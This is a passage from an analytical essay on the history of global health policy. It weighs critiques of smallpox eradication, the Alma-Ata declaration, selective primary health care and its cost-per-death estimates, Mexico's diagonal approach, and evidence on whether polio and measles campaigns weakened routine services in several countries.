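Birn also calls smallpox an odd priority, because by the 1960s it was an important health problem only in South Asia, parts of Africa and a few other places. But hundreds of millions of people lived in those places, and Birn herself accepts a figure of two million deaths a year in that decade.

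Birn is more persuasive when she argues that a campaign was only one way to end smallpox. Uruguay's government began vaccinating in 1836, and by 1908 two-thirds of the population had been vaccinated, including almost 90 per cent of people in the capital. Vaccination became compulsory after a senior health official caught smallpox on an inspection in 1910 and died. In such countries smallpox control grew along with the welfare state. She concludes that the disease survived elsewhere because poverty, the legacy of imperialism and weak health systems had kept an existing vaccine from people. Henderson could have agreed about the weak health systems and still asked how long people in India or Ethiopia should have waited for a welfare state.

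Birn's case is also partly political. She objects to treating health as a series of technical problems, and asks whether the United States and the Soviet Union supported the campaign out of generosity or self-interest. These judgements depend on what one wants from public health and can't be settled by counting cases. Birn nonetheless ends by calling for targeted efforts within universal health services. She also thinks Mahler exaggerated the danger from smallpox's success, because the economic crisis of the early 1980s and the rightward turn in Western politics obstructed primary health care much more.

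### Banerji's evidence from India

Debabar Banerji, an Indian public health scholar, was far angrier. He mainly attacked the global programmes that WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank promoted after Alma-Ata, particularly those for immunization, AIDS and tuberculosis. He accused them of "intellectual fascism". He also had data, which is easy to miss because of his language.

India began the world's largest immunization programme in 1985. Four years later the government, WHO and UNICEF reviewed it together. By Banerji's account they found that:

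- vaccines had reached less than a fifth of children in the two-thirds of the population that included most of the poor and most infant deaths;
- officials had exaggerated coverage by 100 per cent or more to please their superiors;
- there was almost no disease surveillance;
- at least 56 people had died as a result of the vaccination process.

A national survey in 1992–1993 found that only 35.4 per cent of eligible children were fully vaccinated. In many of the populous states with the worst infant mortality, the figure was between 9 and 22 per cent. Yet in 1998 two writers from the immunization programme repeated the claim that 80 per cent of the world's children received this protection.

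These figures weaken the claim that the programme was working well in India, but they don't refute the global claim, because a world average can be high while India's is low. Banerji assumed, but did not show, that poorer countries had done worse. His complaint that the programme began without reliable figures on disease is harder to answer, because without them nobody could tell how much illness the programme had prevented. Henderson would have had to agree with this complaint, since he wanted every health programme to have surveillance.

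Banerji's other empirical claim is that the global programmes deprived ordinary services of resources. He reports that WHO cut the staff of its own tuberculosis unit to barely one person in the 1980s, before declaring the disease a global emergency in the 1990s. In 1992–1993 India's government reduced health spending by 20 per cent under conditions set by the International Monetary Fund, while a new AIDS programme took almost a quarter of the allocation. This evidence is suggestive, but it can't separate the effects of the cuts, the AIDS programme and India's family planning drive, which Banerji also blamed, because all three affected the same clinics.

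His political explanation is that the ruling classes of rich countries saw the Declaration as a threat and invented selective primary health care as "retribution". His main evidence is the speed of the response and the refusal of international agencies to answer their critics. But officials who sincerely believed that a short list of interventions would save more children might have acted the same way. Even if he was wrong about their motives, that would not affect the vaccination figures.

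### Objections to the Declaration

Critics called the plan unrealistic. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* reports that the Alma-Ata conference agreed on its objective but not on how to reach it, and that the plan then faced recession, resistance from health professionals and a lack of political will.

The joint report had already warned that doctors' organisations and medical industries might resist a fairer distribution of resources, and called strong political will the most important factor in overcoming such obstacles. It proposed to interest manufacturers in the large market for simple equipment and to win doctors over by involving them. But the programme required much more than doctors' cooperation. Better nutrition might mean changing who owned the land. Article III of the Alma-Ata declaration based health for all on a New International Economic Order, the developing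 countries' demand for an equal place in a world economy still shaped by colonial power, and Article X proposed using money freed by disarmament. Supporters can fairly reply that every health programme depends on politics, as the smallpox budget did when it passed by two votes, but winning that vote in Geneva was much easier than establishing a new economic order.

The Declaration also had no budget. WHO and UNICEF explained how a government should divide the money, giving each community a spending limit based on standard costs, but they named no total. They thought that taxation might prove quite inadequate in farming societies, that social security tended to favour small groups and that fees for each treatment could not work widely. Each country would have to find its own method. A single world figure would have meant little when every country was to design its own services, and an estimate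 does not guarantee funds, as WHO's tiny smallpox budget for 1960 had shown. But without an estimate, nobody could calculate how much money primary health care lacked.

The goal was also hard to measure. *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?* (Walraven, 2019) calls it aspirational because it rested on WHO's definition of health as complete well-being. Mahler said he had meant an acceptable level of health, shared fairly, which was a more modest goal but no easier to measure. WHO and UNICEF suggested assessing several things, including children's health, access to safe water and whether people used the services within their reach. To be within reach, a clinic had to be near enough, affordable, culturally acceptable and open when people needed it. These are sensible tests of a local service, but each country was left to choose its own indicators, so a government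 could always point to one that was improving. Walraven supports the Alma-Ata principles but found that the declaration governments signed at Astana in 2018 lacked specific actions, as the original had forty years earlier.

The Declaration puts the people most in need first but does not rank diseases or services. This mattered most to a minister who could afford only three of the eight elements. The Declaration's supporters opposed a ranking on principle, because an order fixed in Geneva would have taken the choice away from the communities that were supposed to make it. WHO and UNICEF accepted that a country might begin in a few regions, or with a few of the elements, provided it eventually added the rest. They did not say which elements should come first, and late in 1979 Walsh and Warren published a list of priorities.

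## Two compromises: selective primary health care and campaigns that build services

Julia Walsh worked at Harvard Medical School and Kenneth Warren at the Rockefeller Foundation, Fred Soper's former employer. In *Selective Primary Health Care*, a reprint of their 1979 article, Walsh and Warren (1980) called the goal set at Alma-Ata "above reproach" but thought it unattainable because it would cost too much and need too many trained people. The World Bank had estimated that building clinics and training health workers for all the poor in developing countries would cost between $5.4 billion and $9.3 billion by 2000, excluding salaries, maintenance and fresh supplies of drugs. Until governments could find the money and staff, Walsh and Warren wanted them to concentrate on the few diseases that caused the most deaths and that medicine already knew how to prevent or treat.

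### How Walsh and Warren ranked diseases

They asked how many people had each infection, how badly it disabled them, how often it killed them, and how well and how cheaply a health service could control it. They explained the method with three examples. Lassa fever, a viral disease of West Africa, had killed between 30 and 66 per cent of patients in the few known outbreaks. But nobody knew how it spread, there was no vaccine, and treatment required plasma from survivors, so a programme against it would have achieved little. Roundworm infected a billion people but seldom killed them or made them seriously ill, and treated people kept catching it again. Of the three, they favoured spending on malaria, because it infected more than 300 million people a year and killed about a million children in Africa alone, and spraying or preventive drugs could control it fairly cheaply.

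Walsh and Warren gave high priority to diarrhoeal diseases, measles, malaria, whooping cough, schistosomiasis and neonatal tetanus. All except schistosomiasis affect young children more than adults, and children under five accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of all deaths in most poor countries.

The feasibility test kept some major killers off the list. Pneumonia and other respiratory infections caused a large share of child deaths, but Walsh and Warren gave them only medium priority because they were hard to prevent and treat. In the Narangwal research project in Indian villages, penicillin injections had halved mortality among children with signs of pneumonia, but Walsh and Warren wanted more trials before anyone relied on the treatment. For tuberculosis and leprosy, which took years to treat, they suggested paying for research into better drugs and vaccines.

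Polio was also in the middle group because it was common and preventable but rarely fatal. A ranking by illness and death does not count the benefit of ending a disease permanently, so Walsh and Warren's method offers no support for the polio eradication campaign that the World Health Assembly approved nine years later.

The package they proposed was for children up to the age of three and women of childbearing age. It consisted of:

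- vaccines against measles, diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus for children
- tetanus vaccine for pregnant women
- encouragement of long-term breastfeeding
- chloroquine, a malaria drug, for young children with fever in malarious areas
- packets of oral rehydration salts, which parents dissolve in water for a child with diarrhoea, and instructions for using them

Where a district could not afford clinics, a mobile team could bring all this every four to six months. In the hypothetical village, the vaccination team would return two or three times a year with more supplies, and the country would not hire the nurse until it could pay her.

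### The cost of preventing a death

Walsh and Warren compared strategies by their cost per death prevented. They used published studies and a model rural district of 500,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa.

| Strategy | Cost per person per year | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic primary health care, range | $0.40–7.50 | $144–20,000 (infants) |
| Basic primary health care, median | $2.00 | $700 |
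| Mosquito control for malaria | $2.00 | $600 (infants) |
| River blindness control | $0.90 | Few infant or child deaths |
| Snail control for schistosomiasis | $3.70 | Few infant or child deaths |
| Community water and sanitation | $30–54 (to build) | $3,600–4,300 (infants and children) |
| Nutrition supplements at Narangwal | $1.75 | $213 (infants), $3,000 (children) |
| Selective primary health care | $0.25 | $200–250 (infants and children) |

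The malaria figure can be worked out by hand. Spraying houses costs $2 per person a year, or $2,000 for 1,000 people. Those 1,000 people have 46 babies a year. At an infant mortality rate of 147 per 1,000 births, nearly seven die before their first birthday. Studies in tropical Africa had found that spraying halved infant mortality, so it saves about 3.4 of them. Dividing $2,000 by 3.4 gives roughly $590 per infant death averted, which Walsh and Warren rounded to $600.

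The result depends heavily on which deaths are counted. Spraying also protects older children and adults, and it had cut deaths at all ages by about 40 per cent. In a population of 1,000 with 19 deaths a year, that means seven or eight fewer deaths, at about $250 per death averted. Walsh and Warren gave the $250 figure in their text, but their table included only the $600 per infant death averted, beside a figure for the selective package that covered both infants and young children. If deaths at all ages are counted, spraying was about as good value as the package they recommended.

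Their better reason to doubt spraying was that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT. DDT took about a third of a spraying budget, and replacement insecticides would cost five to ten times as much, so the whole programme would cost 2.3 to 4 times as much.

The figure for the selective package also had the least evidence behind it. As Walsh and Warren acknowledged, nobody had yet tried such a package. They assumed that teams would reach half the mothers and children, and used separate studies of each disease to predict the fall in deaths. They took the cost of a visit, $1.26 per patient, from Gish and Walker's study of health services in Botswana. Gish soon became one of Walsh and Warren's critics. The figures for basic primary health care came from seven projects that had been carried out, though several lacked a comparison group. Medical care at Narangwal, the cheapest of the seven,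 cost less per infant saved than the untested package.

A low cost per death prevented also doesn't mean that many lives are saved. In the model district, the package would cost $125,000 a year and prevent between 500 and 625 deaths, while spraying would cost $1 million and save nearly 1,700 infants. A minister with $125,000 had good reason to choose the package, but it wasn't clear from the table what a minister with $1 million should choose.

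### From Bellagio to the immunization goal of 1990

In 1979 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations held a conference at Bellagio, in Italy, where selective primary health care won influential supporters. According to *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, these supporters included Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, and James Grant of UNICEF. Grant's support meant that WHO lost its most important ally, UNICEF, which had prepared the Alma-Ata conference with it only the year before.

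Under Grant, UNICEF turned the idea into a programme called GOBI, which stands for growth monitoring (weighing children regularly to catch malnutrition early), oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunization. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* reports that UNICEF later added family planning, female education and food supplements, and that the programme increased UNICEF's influence in poor countries and reduced WHO's. Walsh and Warren had not included growth monitoring in their package, and they had set aside the wider causes of ill health, such as women's lack of education.

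Immunization also had a deadline of 1990, by which UNICEF and WHO wanted to immunize the world's children, and they came to treat 80 per cent coverage as success. They later estimated that worldwide DTP3 coverage rose from about a fifth of infants in 1980 to about three-quarters in 1990. Coverage then slipped slightly and rose no further in the 1990s. This gives some support to critics who thought that a push towards a deadline would not leave services able to keep improving, although most of the gain of the 1980s lasted beyond 1990.

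*How to cut child mortality in half again* (2026) reports that health specialists credit GOBI and a later programme for common childhood illnesses with at least part of the halving of child mortality in recent decades. It adds that these programmes narrowed Alma-Ata's vision to a limited set of conditions.

Mothers were among those left out. *Lives in the balance* draws on interviews with people who worked in international health at the time. They said specialists were complaining by the early 1980s that child health had displaced maternal health. Walsh and Warren's calculation explains how this could happen. Its last column counts infant and child deaths, so saving a woman in labour would not have improved any strategy's score. Even the tetanus vaccine for pregnant women was included to protect their newborns.

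### The dispute over water and over who decides

John Briscoe, an environmental engineer at the University of North Carolina, thought the comparison was unfair to water projects. In *Water Supply and Health in Developing Countries* (1984), he objected that Walsh and Warren had used the gross cost of building and running these projects. He argued that they should have used the net cost, which leaves out money that families already spend on water and could spend on a better supply.

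His main example was Lima. Households that bought water from street vendors paid 105 soles a month and used 23 litres per person a day, while households with an indoor tap paid 35 soles and used 152 litres. A family that switched from the vendor to the tap would get more than six times as much water for a third of the money. Payments like these could cover much, and sometimes all, of the cost of the pipes.

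The objection is convincing for cities, but Walsh and Warren's model district was rural, and many rural families fetch their own water and pay no vendor. Briscoe said that rural people were often similarly willing to pay, though his detailed figures were from Lima.

Briscoe also thought that Walsh and Warren had understated the effect of water supplies on health. They expected public standpipes to reduce deaths from most kinds of diarrhoea by no more than 5 per cent. A fuller review had found a median reduction in diarrhoeal disease of 34 per cent in 11 studies of standpipes, and of 40 per cent in four studies where both the quality and the supply of water were better. These studies observed people who already had different supplies, so some of the difference may reflect wealth. They also measured illness, whereas Walsh and Warren had estimated deaths. Briscoe urged caution in interpreting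 such studies.

Even Briscoe's figures would not have put water first on cost alone. If standpipes prevented eight times as many deaths as Walsh and Warren assumed, the gross cost would still be about $450 to $540 per death prevented, roughly twice that of the selective package. The argument for water therefore depends on its net cost and its other benefits. Walsh and Warren had admitted leaving out illness, disability and the time women would save. They had also declined to give a cost per child death for river blindness control, because the disease blinds people more often than it kills them. Briscoe wanted them to make the same allowance for water.

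The time women would save mattered to the selective package itself, because a mother treating diarrhoea with oral rehydration has to keep giving a sick child fluid by spoon or cup, which is slow and tiring. In parts of East Africa, rural families spent up to 264 minutes a day carrying water. A tap could give a mother time to use the packets the mobile team had left.

Briscoe wanted poor women to choose between such benefits. He cited evidence from Kenya that rural women gave high priority to saving time on water, while village leaders, who were men, gave it low priority. This evidence is awkward for supporters of Alma-Ata as well as for Walsh and Warren, because an elected village committee might have made the same choice as the male leaders.

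Susan Rifkin and Gill Walt, of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, objected to the whole approach. Rifkin and Walt (1986), in *Why Health Improves*, argued that comprehensive and selective primary health care were irreconcilable. In their view, selective care departed from the Alma-Ata model on four points:

- It measured health as the absence of disease.
- It aimed to reduce disease for the least money, and did not ask whether the result was fair.
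- It kept the problem with the medical profession.
- It expected villagers to accept what professionals had chosen for them.

They summed this up as a disagreement about who controls health improvements and how long those improvements should take.

Rifkin and Walt are right that the goals can conflict. If villagers' control over their health care is valuable in itself, a list drawn up by outside experts doesn't give them any. Their argument is weaker for services. A measles vaccine protects a child whoever chose it, and the Alma-Ata declaration included immunization among its eight elements. Walsh and Warren called comprehensive care the best solution, and a government could begin with their list and add to it. Banerji raised a more practical problem, that people with diseases not on the list would go on suffering. How long they suffered depended on how soon governments added to the list.

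### How an interim strategy became permanent

Walsh and Warren called selective care an interim strategy in their subtitle, but they gave no end date or steps for moving beyond it. *Systemic path to global health 2050*, published in April 2026, finds that disease-specific strategies still dominate. It gives the example of a recent plan, from a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet*, that concentrates on 15 priority conditions.

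In interviews for *Primary healthcare implementation in practice*, health managers in Ghana attributed this to scarce resources, donor influence and a lack of political will to restructure the health system.

Resources became much scarcer in the 1980s. After oil prices jumped in 1973, oil-exporting countries deposited their profits in Western banks, which lent the money to developing countries. Interest rates then rose sharply. In 1982, Mexico announced that it could not make payments on its debts of about $80 billion, and Chile and Peru soon faced emergencies of their own. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank offered new loans on condition that governments reformed their economies, often by cutting public spending. Comprehensive primary health care was especially vulnerable to these cuts because it depends on salaries and supplies that a government must pay for every year.

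The debt crisis can't have produced selective care, because Walsh and Warren wrote three years before Mexico's announcement. It does help explain why so many governments failed to go further. But Mahler argued in a 1982 speech in Manila that a recession made cheap basic care more necessary, since costly medical technology would soon leave even fewer people with access to care.

Governments had been slow to change their priorities. In 1981 Mahler commissioned a study from Lee Howard, a former health director of the US aid agency, who interviewed donors. Howard found that few countries had reorganised their health plans around Health for All, and that they often asked donors to pay for institutional medicine. The donors had an interest in blaming the recipients, but if they were right, debt was not the only reason for the lack of political will.

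Unger and Killingsworth, as summarised by Rifkin and Walt, pointed out that donors preferred selective care because it produces results they can record and because cost-effectiveness arguments appeal to them. *Health systems frameworks in their political context* adds that selective care also suited political elites who felt threatened by village participation, and health professionals who feared for their role.

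Donors disagreed. Bernhard Liese, a World Bank health official, remembered the Bank as "sitting somewhere on the fence" between WHO and the Rockefeller Foundation. In 1980 the Bank's directors endorsed preventive care, low-cost technology and community participation, though the Bank doubted that primary health care was yet more than a slogan in most countries. The Bank's leadership and approach to development changed soon afterwards.

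Funding after 2000 suggests that donors' preferences held back comprehensive care more than a shortage of money did. Funds for global health more than doubled, but the new programmes at first concentrated on particular diseases, above all AIDS. If lack of money had been the main obstacle, donors could have spent some of the increase on comprehensive care.

Smallpox seems to have had less influence. Walsh and Warren cited the campaign only as evidence that mobile teams could vaccinate people, and they were proposing to control diseases, not to eradicate them. The Rockefeller Foundation had supported campaigns against single diseases long before the smallpox programme began. The success of 1977 may well have made donors more confident, but there is little evidence for this. *Disease in a Debt Crisis* dates the renewed enthusiasm for eradication to after the decline of Health for All, so the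 enthusiasm is unlikely to have caused the decline.

### The diagonal approach in Mexico

The second compromise came from Mexico, where child deaths kept falling through the debt crisis. Mexican health officials believed they had found a way to use programmes against particular diseases to strengthen general health services. Jaime Sepúlveda, of the country's National Institute of Public Health, and Julio Frenk, its health minister from 2000 to 2006, made the name "diagonal approach" known abroad.

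*Aumento de la sobrevida en menores de cinco años en México* (Sepúlveda, Bustreo and colleagues, 2007) describes 25 years of Mexican programmes that began vertically and came to link clinics with people's homes. After a sudden rise in deaths from diarrhoea in 1983, the government introduced oral rehydration. Programmes for universal vaccination and clean water followed, as did National Health Weeks. The vaccination programme gave every child a vaccination card and an individual computer record. Before 1990, officials had used unreliable administrative figures to measure coverage.

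Deaths of children under five fell from about 64 per 1,000 births in 1980 to 23 in 2005. Infant deaths from diarrhoea fell from 1,163 per 100,000 births to 71. Over the same years, deaths from suffocation and injury during birth fell by only 16 per cent. Vaccines and rehydration salts do not help a baby who cannot breathe at birth, so reducing these deaths still depended on skilled care in childbirth.

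Sepúlveda and colleagues could not establish that their approach caused the improvement. The timing offers some support, since deaths of under-fives from diarrhoea fell by 37 per cent between 1985 and 1990 and by 61 per cent in the next five years, when the vaccination and water programmes were running. But overall child mortality had already dropped by a fifth between 1980 and 1985, before most of this work began. Sepúlveda and colleagues also found that mortality was associated with women's education, social protection, water and sanitation. Supporters of Alma-Ata emphasised these causes, and Mexico was working on them at the same time.

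The managers of a diagonal programme run a disease campaign and also aim to leave local health workers better equipped or better trained. Adding tasks to a campaign is not enough to make it diagonal. If a polio team hands out vitamin capsules along with its vaccine, the children benefit, but the nurse at the health post has the same equipment and training as before. Ethiopia's use of polio funds is one example of the diagonal approach, and governments have also tried to keep polio staff on in other jobs. The idea resembles Gonzalez's 1965 proposal to retrain campaign workers as general health staff.

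The diagonal approach also addresses a different question from selective primary health care. Walsh and Warren asked which services a poor country should buy first, while supporters of the diagonal approach ask how money for one disease can help against all the others.

### Nepal's measles campaign of 2012

Few researchers had measured whether a vaccination campaign could strengthen routine immunization before Nepal's government and its partners tried to use one that way. About six months before a campaign against measles, rubella and polio, they planned additions to it, which Wallace, Bohara and colleagues (2017) describe in *Impact of an Intervention to Use a Measles, Rubella, and Polio Mass Vaccination Campaign*. Trainers reminded vaccinators that the safety rules they were learning also applied to routine sessions. Parents of infants received a card inviting them back for the other vaccines.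 Health workers had to list hard-to-reach villages and include them in their plans for routine outreach sessions.

The organisers used these additions throughout the country. The campaign targeted 5.7 million children aged nine months to 14 years and reached 91 per cent of them.

To measure the effect, researchers visited the same 100 randomly chosen health facilities in Nepal's Central Region in January 2012 and again in September 2013, about eight months after the campaign there. At each facility, they interviewed the main vaccinator and watched a day's routine vaccinations. The following changes were all statistically significant.

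| Finding at the health facility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Had a detailed plan for routine immunization | 20% | 37% |
| Had a map of its area | 20% | 32% |
| Had a refrigerator for vaccine | 14% | 23% |
| Had held all its outreach sessions | 83% | 96% |
| Vaccinator always told parents when to return | 4% | 17% |
| Vaccinator knew what counts as a measles outbreak | 95% | 74% |
| Vaccinator would treat a child with a severe reaction | 94% | 83% |
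| Vaccinator would still encourage vaccination of a mildly ill child | 85% | 65% |

The gains were mostly in equipment and planning, and the losses were mostly in vaccinators' knowledge. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training, which passed from regional officials down to local staff and may have become less accurate on the way. About 42 per cent of vaccinators said they had made a list of high-risk communities, and 62 per cent of those had used it to choose new outreach sites. So about a quarter of the facilities used campaign information to change routine services.

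During the campaign, a fifth of the facilities cancelled at least one routine vaccination session, although trainers had told them to keep all sessions running.

The whole country received the additions, so the study had no control group. It can't separate their effect from that of the campaign, or from anything else that changed in the 20 months between the surveys. The researchers knew of no other project to strengthen routine immunization in that period, which makes the comparison somewhat more credible. They did not measure whether more children received their routine vaccines. An increase would have been hard to detect in Nepal, where DTP3 coverage was already near 90 per cent. A country with weaker services might gain more from a refrigerator and a map, but cancelled sessions might also do it more harm.

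The programme's staff had been reluctant because they worried that the extra work would lower the quality of the campaign. They admitted afterwards that they had treated this work as a distant second priority. Wallace and colleagues recommended a shorter list of additions and one person responsible for promoting them. That might have helped, but the more basic weakness of a diagonal programme is that its managers answer first for how many children the campaign reaches. Unless somebody also holds them responsible for what the clinic gains, they will tend to neglect the clinic when time is short.

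### Tuberculosis and the monthly home visit

*Resolving the vertical versus horizontal conundrum* (Perry, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes having general health workers take on the work of disease programmes, rather than asking a campaign to strengthen general services. Its main example is tuberculosis. About 10.7 million people fell ill with it in 2024, and health services failed to diagnose or report some 2.4 million of them. Traditional programmes wait for people with symptoms to come to a clinic, which may be far away, and employ separate tuberculosis workers to trace patients' contacts.

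The plan has two kinds of community health worker. A part-time worker would visit about 25 households every month. A full-time worker would lead eight part-time workers and provide more skilled services, such as care during pregnancy. At each home, the part-time worker would ask about symptoms of tuberculosis, collect a sputum sample if necessary and later make sure the patient finished treatment. She would also deal with immunization, family planning, high blood pressure and other matters. This combines the active case-finding that smallpox eradication depended on with the general service that Mahler wanted for tuberculosis.

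The model comes from BRAC, a Bangladeshi group that is the world's largest non-governmental organisation. In 1984 it began teaching women who already made monthly home visits how to look for people who had been coughing for more than two weeks. Government laboratories examined their samples, and the women supervised the treatment. By 1997 tuberculosis was half as common in areas with the programme as in areas without it. Across Bangladesh, health services detected 20 per cent of tuberculosis cases in 1987 and 69 per cent in 2024, and the share of patients whose treatment succeeded rose from 20 to 96 per cent.

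This is a good record, though several BRAC employees helped write the paper. The comparison between areas does not show how similar they were before the programme began, and the national figures reflect the government's work and the country's development as well as BRAC's work. The programme also relied partly on vertical funding, notably from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, along with money from other donors and BRAC's own businesses. A poor country without these sources of income might find it hard to copy the programme.

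Perry and colleagues put the cost of the new programme at $26 per person a year, about four times what an average community health worker programme costs now. They expect a return of $13 for every dollar over 20 years, from lower spending on health care and a healthier, more productive population. The estimate comes from an investment case by teams at UNICEF and Johns Hopkins University, where Perry works. Nobody has yet run the programme in full, which was also true of Walsh and Warren's package in 1979. It would also cost about a hundred times as much per person as that package, and inflation accounts for only a small part of the difference. A country of 50 million people would have to spend $1.3 billion a year while donors are cutting aid. The health ministry would have to pay the workers every month, but much of the return would go to households and employers over two decades.

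## Do campaigns weaken routine health services while they run?

Henderson conceded that the malaria eradication programme had drawn good people out of general health services by paying them more. The smallpox programme could not afford to do that. It mostly borrowed health workers who already had other jobs, so routine services lost the work those people would otherwise have done while they were looking for smallpox.

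### Diverted staff and forced vaccination in the smallpox campaign

India's smallpox programme relied heavily on borrowed health workers. A worker who joined every ten-day house search, at one search every two months, would have spent about 60 days a year on smallpox. Field officers reduced this load by hiring temporary workers from the communities they were trying to vaccinate. But nobody seems to have measured how many clinic sessions or other vaccinations the searches displaced. Researchers can't use DTP3 coverage, the usual measure of routine immunization, because WHO and UNICEF's estimates of it begin in 1980, after smallpox had gone.

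The surviving evidence is mostly anecdotal. In Bangladesh, smallpox vaccinators worked through a cholera epidemic but could do nothing for people with cholera, the more visible and urgent illness. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of lessons from smallpox for malaria, reports that this frustrated the communities they visited. As smallpox became rare, the programme gave its surveillance workers other tasks to keep them motivated, such as surveys of clean water and child deaths.

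Historians have paid more attention to the smallpox campaign's use of force. Paul Greenough studied its last stages in South Asia, from 1973 to 1975, when some American epidemiologists working for WHO intimidated local health officials and coerced people into vaccination. In one case in Bihar in 1975, health officials brought police to a tribal person's home, according to Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus*. Greenough thought coercion had helped contain outbreaks, but that health workers and the public resented it. He also thought it may have turned people against later vaccination campaigns.

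The resentment is well documented, but its effect on later campaigns is a guess. In California Healthline's *Bodies Remember*, the smallpox worker Chandrakant Pandav recalls hesitancy and resistance when he tried to persuade people to accept the vaccine, and the historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya says that "people's bodies still remember what was done to them." To check whether this affected later campaigns, researchers would have to compare later vaccination rates in places where teams had and had not used force. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of smallpox vaccination, because India was running a coercive family planning drive in the same years.

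It is also unclear how often vaccinators used force. Nepali Times calls coerced vaccination uncommon, both worldwide and in South Asia. Bhattacharya's research on India also describes field officers who adapted their methods to local conditions and negotiated carefully with communities. The episodes show that pressure to reach zero cases can lead a campaign to abuse people, but they can't show how much this harmed other health services.

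### The Taylor Commission on the Americas

Polio provides much better evidence, because campaigns against it have run for decades in countries that also carry out large household surveys. The first major study, led by the public health researcher Carl Taylor, covered the Americas. The Pan American Health Organization published the report in 1995, after the region had eliminated polio.

The Taylor Commission relied on interviews and judged the effects of polio campaigns on health systems to be mostly positive, according to *30 years of polio campaigns in Ethiopia, India and Nigeria* (Neel, Closser and colleagues, 2021). It found that polio work had clearly improved how health services were managed, and had modestly improved cooperation between agencies and between health and other sectors. The main negative effect was on scarce resources. The commission wrote that people resented the campaigns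 "because everything else had to be interrupted in order to carry them out". It also noticed that communities were growing tired of the constant emphasis on vaccination.

The commission warned readers not to apply its findings elsewhere. Health services in most of the Americas were already fairly strong, and the region had eliminated polio quickly. A clinic with several nurses can lend one to a campaign for a weekend, but a health post with only one nurse has to close, and it will close many more times if polio persists for twenty years. People who had just taken part in a historic success may also have remembered the work favorably.

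Smaller studies in Asia in the late 1990s found mixed effects. In Laos, polio eradication brought new health infrastructure, but in Nepal the campaigns interfered with the timing of family planning work.

### Why frequent campaigns and poor services go together

In 2011 the Gates Foundation, a major supporter of polio eradication, commissioned a study of the countries where polio had proved hardest to eliminate. Svea Closser of Middlebury College led it. In *Methods for evaluating the impact of vertical programs on health systems*, Closser, Rosenthal and colleagues (2012) expected the first campaigns in a country to help routine services by bringing in equipment, training and supervision. As the number of campaigns rose, to as many as 11 a year in parts of South Asia, they expected the extra work to take staff and resources away from those services.

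They tested this with regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured conditions constant. The general form was:

H₂ = f(H₁, M, I, C)

H₂ is the coverage of a service, such as DTP3 vaccination, at the end of a period, and H₁ is its coverage at the start. M is the number of years since the first house-to-house polio campaign, and I is the number of campaigns in the period. C stands for other conditions, such as income, schooling, political violence and health spending.

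*The impact of polio eradication on routine immunization and primary health care* (Closser, Cox and colleagues, 2014) reported no compelling evidence that polio eradication had widespread effects, good or bad, on routine immunization or maternal care. The study's web supplement of the same title (2012) explains why the question was so hard to answer.

One difficulty in measuring the effect of campaigns is that governments may run more of them where routine services are already weak. Suppose one district vaccinates 80 per cent of its children and has no polio, so the government runs two campaigns a year there. Another vaccinates only 30 per cent because its clinics lack staff. Polio persists there, so the government runs eight. A researcher who compares the two districts will find that more campaigns go with worse routine coverage, even if no campaign has caused either district to miss a routine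 dose.

Comparing changes over time instead of levels solves only part of the problem. In Nigeria, DTP3 coverage improved between 2003 and 2008, but least in the areas with the most campaigns. Those areas had also started with the lowest coverage and were poorer and less stable, so their clinics might have improved slowly even without campaigns. Political and religious leaders in three northern states had also organised a boycott of the polio vaccine in 2003, claiming it might cause infertility or contain HIV.

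The other difficulty is that most countries began their campaigns at about the same time, around 1996, so there were no similar countries without campaigns to compare them with. Governments were also decentralising their health services in those years, and global immunization policy and funding were changing. DTP3 coverage rose after the campaigns began, especially where it had been low, but the rise had started before them and continued for ten years or more, so other causes probably contributed.

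Results within countries did not agree with each other:

- In Nepal, DTP3 coverage improved faster in regions with up to about two campaigns a year, but further campaigns brought no extra gain.
- In India, coverage in states with average or better services seemed to fall as campaigns rose to three or four a year. The effect was small compared with the margin of error.
- In Pakistan, the researchers ran 75 separate analyses. Eighteen were statistically significant at the 90 per cent level, when chance alone would produce seven or eight, but they pointed in different directions.

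These results are good evidence against a large, uniform effect, but much weaker evidence that campaigns are harmless. The global analysis used national averages, which hide a district with eleven campaigns in a country that has few. Hardly any places had both good services and many campaigns, so the regressions could not show whether stronger services would have coped with the same number of campaigns.

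### Eight districts during a polio campaign

Researchers spent six weeks in each of eight districts in seven countries. They followed a campaign, watched clinics on campaign days and ordinary days, and interviewed around 50 people in most districts. The table combines several of the findings in the web supplement. The DTP3 figures are for the region around each district and come from surveys done between 2001 and 2011.

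| District | Campaigns in 2011 | Campaign days per worker per year | DTP3 coverage | Routine services during campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purba Champaran, Bihar, India | 9–10 | 77 | 46% | Health posts stayed open; outreach sessions moved to other days |
| SITE Town, Karachi, Pakistan | 11 | 55 | 48% | Hospitals unaffected; some small clinics cancelled vaccination |
| Kumbotso, Kano, Nigeria | 8 | 32 | 9% | Often interrupted to some extent |
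| Camucuio, Angola | 4 | 9–24 | 27% | Little interruption; volunteers did most of the campaign work |
| South Omo, Ethiopia | 2 | 12 | 38% | Small health posts usually closed |
| Nizamabad, Andhra Pradesh, India | 2 | 10 | 61% | No interruption visible in clinic records |
| Rautahat, Nepal | 4 | 8 | 87% | Some small posts without staff on campaign Sundays |
| Rubavu, Rwanda | 1 | 3–5 | 80% | No interruption seen or reported |

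Surprisingly, health posts in Purba Champaran kept running even though workers there spent more days on polio than anywhere else in the study, about a quarter of a 300-day working year. Managers reassigned staff carefully enough to prevent the closures that occurred in South Omo after only two campaigns. Fewer people were left to do the ordinary work, though, so some of it must have been slower or more limited than usual.

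In Kumbotso the problem was partly one of discipline. Some vaccinators who had no part in the campaign reportedly left their posts as well, because they could get away with it. (The researchers saw complete patient records from only two clinics there, and these showed no obvious interruption, so the finding rests on interviews and observation.)

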